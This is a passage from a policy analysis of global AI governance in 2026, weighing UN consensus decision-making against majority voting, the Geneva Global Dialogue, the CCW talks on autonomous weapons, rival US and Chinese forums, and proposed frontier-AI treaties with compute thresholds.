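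Universal reach matters less than it seems for rules on training frontier models, because few countries have the hardware. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, cites an estimate from the UN panel's first report that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. Rules that bound only those two countries would cover about 90 percent of it. Reach matters more once a model exists, because anyone with enough chips can run published weights in any country. A duty to warn other governments of a dangerous release also requires someone in each government to receive the warning.

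Legitimacy is a stronger argument for consensus, because governments have less reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing. Malaysia and India refused a forest treaty partly because they saw it as outside control. On AI, Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important governance initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. He was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that made the estimate, which also recommended a larger UN role, but the count is easy to check.

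Approval from a hundred governments that host no frontier developer does not restrain OpenAI or DeepSeek. Their approval would help if they later had to refuse imports of untested models or turn away companies looking for a country with lenient rules.

UN bodies are also harder for one government to undo. Britain began a series of AI safety summits in 2023. Within two years, Chesterman notes, Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes, and the summit had become an "AI Action" summit that many attendees compared to a trade show. In May 2026, the G7 updated the Hiroshima process, its voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. A month later, according to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 leaders' texts did not mention it.

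The UN panel, by contrast, got its members despite American opposition because the Assembly could vote. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the next Secretary-General, who takes office in January 2027, cannot abolish the Dialogue on their own because an Assembly resolution created it, though the UN could give it lower priority. Both examples support creating permanent bodies, but they support consensus only so far as it helped to create those bodies.

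Consensus can also give governments wording they can later use in a treaty, as the nuclear accident guidelines did in 1986. The safety wording of resolution 78/265 is too vague to use this way. The experts on autonomous weapons have made more progress, so their talks are a better test of this argument.

### What it costs

Under a strict consensus rule, the state willing to accept the least largely decides what the text can contain. The Assembly's preference for avoiding votes has a similar but milder effect, because sponsors weaken the wording to keep other states from objecting. The passage on testing in resolution 78/265 is an example.

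No vote can make the United States or China ratify a treaty, so for treaties, the weak wording that consensus produces only reflects an unwillingness that was already there. But weak texts can also be used to argue against binding duties. Britain cited the voluntary status of the UN's cyber norms as evidence that no binding duty existed. A strict consensus rule also gives a veto to states with little stake in the subject, which can then trade their agreement for something unrelated.

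The second drawback is that development can crowd out safety. Most governments need computing power, training and money, while a rule on frontier models would mainly regulate companies in other countries. The Group of 77 can block consensus on any text that ignores these needs. Resolution 78/265 accordingly ties nearly everything in it to the Sustainable Development Goals.

Capacity-building is partly a safety measure, since a ministry without engineers or computers can't check a model. It can also help secure agreement, as the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund did, but that fund paid for compliance with specific duties. No UN text on AI offers access to chips or models in exchange for accepting a duty to test, so for now the development passages don't strengthen the safety passages.

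A nonbinding declaration can also reduce the pressure for a binding treaty. A government that has joined a declaration can tell voters it has acted, and officials who might have drafted a treaty prepare the next declaration instead. International talks on forests followed this pattern for decades.

A weak consensus result can sometimes prompt governments to negotiate a stronger agreement. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) revised their rules on landmines by consensus, and the result was so modest that Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. They signed one in December 1997. This depended on a government being ready to lead outside the original forum, and no government has yet issued a similar invitation on frontier AI.

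### Geneva: a meeting with nothing to adopt

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments did not negotiate an outcome. Instead, the two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussion, which no government had to accept or reject. This avoided vetoes, but it also makes the summary weaker legal evidence than a resolution passed without objection, because states never adopted it.

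The meeting drew wide participation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Tanner and colleagues overstate the turnout when they describe all 193 members as sitting at the same table, but no other AI forum comes close to this level of participation.

Accounts differ on whether the United States attended the meeting. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, first refer to its "absence" and then to its decision to stay outside or peripheral. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Sending an adviser to a meeting with more than 60 ministers suggests that the US government was following the process without committing much to it.

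The preparations give the best evidence of crowding out. Six months of consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so neither ranking is a representative poll. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. Many of those who ranked safety first presumably already work on the harms of AI. But only governments can negotiate a text, so their ranking is the one that would shape it.

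Aneja and Gupta also object to the order of the agenda, which put opportunities and access ahead of safety and human rights. They think it shows an assumption that more AI is always desirable. The order alone is weak evidence of that, since each theme had its own plenary. Their criticism that participants rarely discussed who was responsible for the harms is more serious, because a duty has to fall on somebody. Participants paid little attention to the role of frontier companies or the governments promoting them.

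Secretary-General António Guterres did ask for limits, and IISD lists red lines among his four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. Red lines are things that no developer or government may do, whatever the benefits. Chesterman thinks their absence is the main gap in global AI governance, especially for systems that people could not control or contain. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures had asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. CADE identifies the AI divide, capacity, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation as recurring themes in the chairs' summary, but not red lines.

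The panel's report helped the safety side more than the speeches did. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues held on 23 July, several participants said the report had extended the UN's diagnosis beyond capacity-building to safety and security. The report covers dangers to biosecurity, and the panel found that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Yet its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the findings easier for governments to accept, but it leaves governments without a proposal to accept or refuse.

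### Autonomous weapons: talks where everyone has a veto

In the talks on autonomous weapons, states are trying to turn shared language into a treaty by consensus. The talks take place under the CCW, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has five protocols, including one on blinding laser weapons (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

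The laser protocol shows that consensus can produce binding law. The parties adopted it in 1995, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. Armies had hardly begun to use the lasers it banned and saw little need for them, so they gave up almost nothing.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are already in use. In 2023 the parties asked an expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to the UN transcript, the chair told delegates that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026. ThePrint reported in March that the chair expected states to miss that date and found consensus difficult even on nonbinding elements.

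The group did agree on 4 September 2026. Its report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a sensor or computer in a military network might now count as part of a weapon merely because it can feed data into an attack, and a state might then have to review its legality as a weapon. The chair said that the new words meant the same as the old ones and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

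This is constructive ambiguity again, but in a text far more precise than anything the Assembly has said about frontier AI. The text is also the strongest evidence that a consensus process can develop vocabulary for a treaty. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

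The states then had to decide whether to negotiate. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a protocol. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule ending in 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). On 29 October in New York, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons.

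The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording of the mandate changed. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the successive wordings alone show that the mandate was weakened.

| Time | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
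| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | To negotiate an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
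| Saturday, 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions allowing it. The United States wanted voluntary norms. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

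Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 of the 128 parties supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, still called the result "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

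Both reactions are reasonable. Russia and the United States are now committed to two more years of work on an actual text, which is more than they would have accepted if they had boycotted a treaty conference. But the majority kept only the shared vocabulary. It gave up the binding form, the verb and the content of the mandate in return for a process that either opponent can stop in 2028. Talks on frontier AI under the same consensus rule would face at least one of the same opponents, and would lack an advantage the weapons talks had, a treaty already in force with a procedure for adding protocols.

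### Forums with fewer members

One alternative is to leave out the states most likely to object. The Council of Europe tried a version of this with its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan, but without China or Russia.

The smaller group of like-minded governments quickly agreed on a binding text, finished in 2024, but made large concessions. The convention excludes national defence and lets each party choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or address company risks through other measures. It requires governments to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems to human rights, but it has no special rules for frontier models. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe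 members, have ratified it. Golpayegani and colleagues found no ratifications as of March 2026, so the convention was still not in force a year and a half after it opened for signature.

China is building its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. The agreement will presumably create real obligations for its members, such as paying for a secretariat, but an organisation with that purpose is unlikely to begin by restricting Chinese developers.

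The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Its founding declaration is nonbinding and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At its second summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. Its members control much of what a developer needs, so in principle they could make access to chips conditional on safety testing, but they have not proposed this.

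Neither club is likely to produce rules for both leading powers, but Washington and Beijing could negotiate with each other directly. The panel estimates that they control about nine-tenths of the largest AI computing capacity, and both have authority over their own companies. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was one sentence in their accounts of a meeting and had no legal force, but the two governments reached it without waiting for other countries.

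A bilateral agreement would have the fewest vetoes of any arrangement and could cover the most dangerous models at once, but no outside body would maintain it. An American president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, and the next president can abandon it. The agreement would not cover developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral. Other countries would bear the risk of a failure without having had a say, which again gives weight to the argument about legitimacy. The space treaty avoided this problem because the two powers settled the main points and then took the text to the UN. Of the options here, agreement between the main powers followed by consensus has the best record.

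### What Washington and Beijing want now

The United States relies on voluntary measures at home and opposes UN control abroad. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to these models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance and does not directly mention testing. Separately, a government centre for AI standards has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

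The American government increasingly sees frontier models early, but avoids saying that anyone must show them. That difference matters for a treaty. If American officials already evaluated every leading model, an obligation to do so would require little change, just as the sulphur targets required little of countries that were already cutting emissions. It would be harder for Washington to accept that other states could complain if it stopped.

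China requires security assessments at home, mostly of content, and presents itself abroad as the champion of cooperation. Security governance is one of eight areas in a Chinese action plan released in July 2026. That month, China's delegate in the UN's cyber forum spoke of a barrier for frontier models, but as a voluntary norm. China also speaks with the Group of 77, which puts access first. Neither government has proposed a treaty that would limit its own developers.

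### Adopting a treaty by majority

If consensus fails, supporters of a treaty can negotiate without it. International law does not require every state to agree to a treaty's text, and states have several times moved a text out of a consensus body and adopted it by vote.

| Treaty | Why supporters left consensus | How they adopted it | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | India blocked it in the disarmament conference in Geneva | General Assembly, 158–3–5 | Not in force; the United States and China have signed but not ratified |
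| Landmine ban, 1997 | The CCW agreed only on limited rules | Separate conference that allowed votes | In force since 1999 without the United States, Russia or China |
| Arms trade, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria objected | General Assembly, 154–3–23 | In force since 2014; China joined, the United States and Russia have not |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Nuclear powers opposed any talks | UN conference, 122–1–1 | In force since 2021 without any nuclear-armed state |

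All four routes produced a text, and three produced a treaty in force. None persuaded the states whose conduct mattered most to join, and neither did the 1982 vote on the law of the sea. The landmine ban achieved the most without those states. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped, even among countries that stayed out, because the weapon had become stigmatized and most armies could manage without it. The effect has limits. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

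Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because the governments that have it expect it to matter greatly. Few of them would give up an advantage out of embarrassment. A majority treaty on AI would need another way to bring outsiders in, and the best candidate is trade. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave producers in those countries a reason to support membership. Members of an AI treaty could ban untested models from their markets. This would work only if enough large markets joined and their companies could tolerate losing access to the best models.

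Voting would also help after adoption, because a single member could otherwise block updates to an outdated computation threshold, as a few exporters have kept asbestos off the chemicals list. States could adopt an AI treaty by consensus and still let members vote on thresholds, as the high seas biodiversity agreement does for protected areas.

### The main treaty proposals

Researchers and campaigners have published many proposals since 2023. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals up to early 2025 and identified three levels of control, each set by a threshold of training computation. Developers would have to meet safety requirements above the first threshold, only a joint international laboratory could build models above the second, and nobody could build models above the third. Few proposals include all three levels.

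| Proposal | Where control begins | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ operations | Regulation; in a related plan, only a multinational body may go above 10²⁴ |
| Bilge | 10²³ operations | Only a joint laboratory may train; a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | An international body certifies countries whose regulation meets a standard |
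| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A "tolerable" level of risk, with no number | A joint laboratory; a ban at "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls exist |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A computation threshold | Audits of models, security and company governance; national institutes can order a pause |

California's law applies from 10²⁶ operations, four times the level at which Bilge would ban training. A treaty with his thresholds would therefore have to outlaw models that companies already sell. Governments are much more likely to accept a duty to test such models than a duty to withdraw them, so the lowest thresholds are now mainly useful for showing how worried the people who proposed them were.

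The proposals also differ on who has the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence that a model is safe. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and suggests tests that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Uncertainty delays a release if developers have the burden, but lets it go ahead if governments do. The United States would find the second arrangement easier to accept, which matters in a forum that decides by consensus.

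The certification plan by Trager and colleagues best suits a treaty without universal membership, because members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and would stop selling those countries specialised chips. The joint laboratory suits such a treaty least, since it makes little sense unless the United States and China both give up building the largest models alone. The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues falls in between. Its audits could begin among the countries that already have AI safety institutes, but a pause order from that network would have little effect on an American company unless the US government had agreed to enforce it.

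### May 2027 and the review of the Compact

Unlike the Geneva summary, any common understandings from the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would have been agreed by governments. The Assembly scheduled the review of the Global Digital Compact for its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, though Tanner and colleagues describe the review as coinciding with the Dialogue. Governments will thus have some months between the Dialogue and the review to turn a common understanding into a decision.

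The most achievable plan comes from Costa Rica, which proposed in Geneva that countries reach minimum interoperability by 2027. Chatham House takes this to mean shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and methods for evaluating models in several languages. It regards these as technical measures that governments can build even while tensions rise. This is a little optimistic, since the definition of an incident determines what a company must disclose. But a common incident report would be AI's closest equivalent to the 1985 nuclear guidelines, and would be ready for use if a disaster made governments want a treaty.

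The Dialogue could also end after 2027, because the Assembly has mandated no later meeting. The panel's members serve for three years, so if governments do not renew the Dialogue, the panel will keep writing reports without a regular meeting of states to receive them. Votes by the United States in 2026 suggest it might refuse to join a consensus on renewal, but the Assembly could then renew the mandate by majority.

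A majority could also ask for something more ambitious, such as a working group to draft a treaty on incident reporting and testing. The cybercrime convention began with a Russian-sponsored mandate that 60 states opposed, and most of them joined the talks anyway. An AI mandate would do better with a less divisive sponsor and a subject narrow enough to keep out disputes over chips and political content. Costa Rica, which helped negotiate the panel's founding resolution, would be a plausible sponsor. It would still have to decide whether to hold the vote or spend another year looking for wording that the United States would not block.
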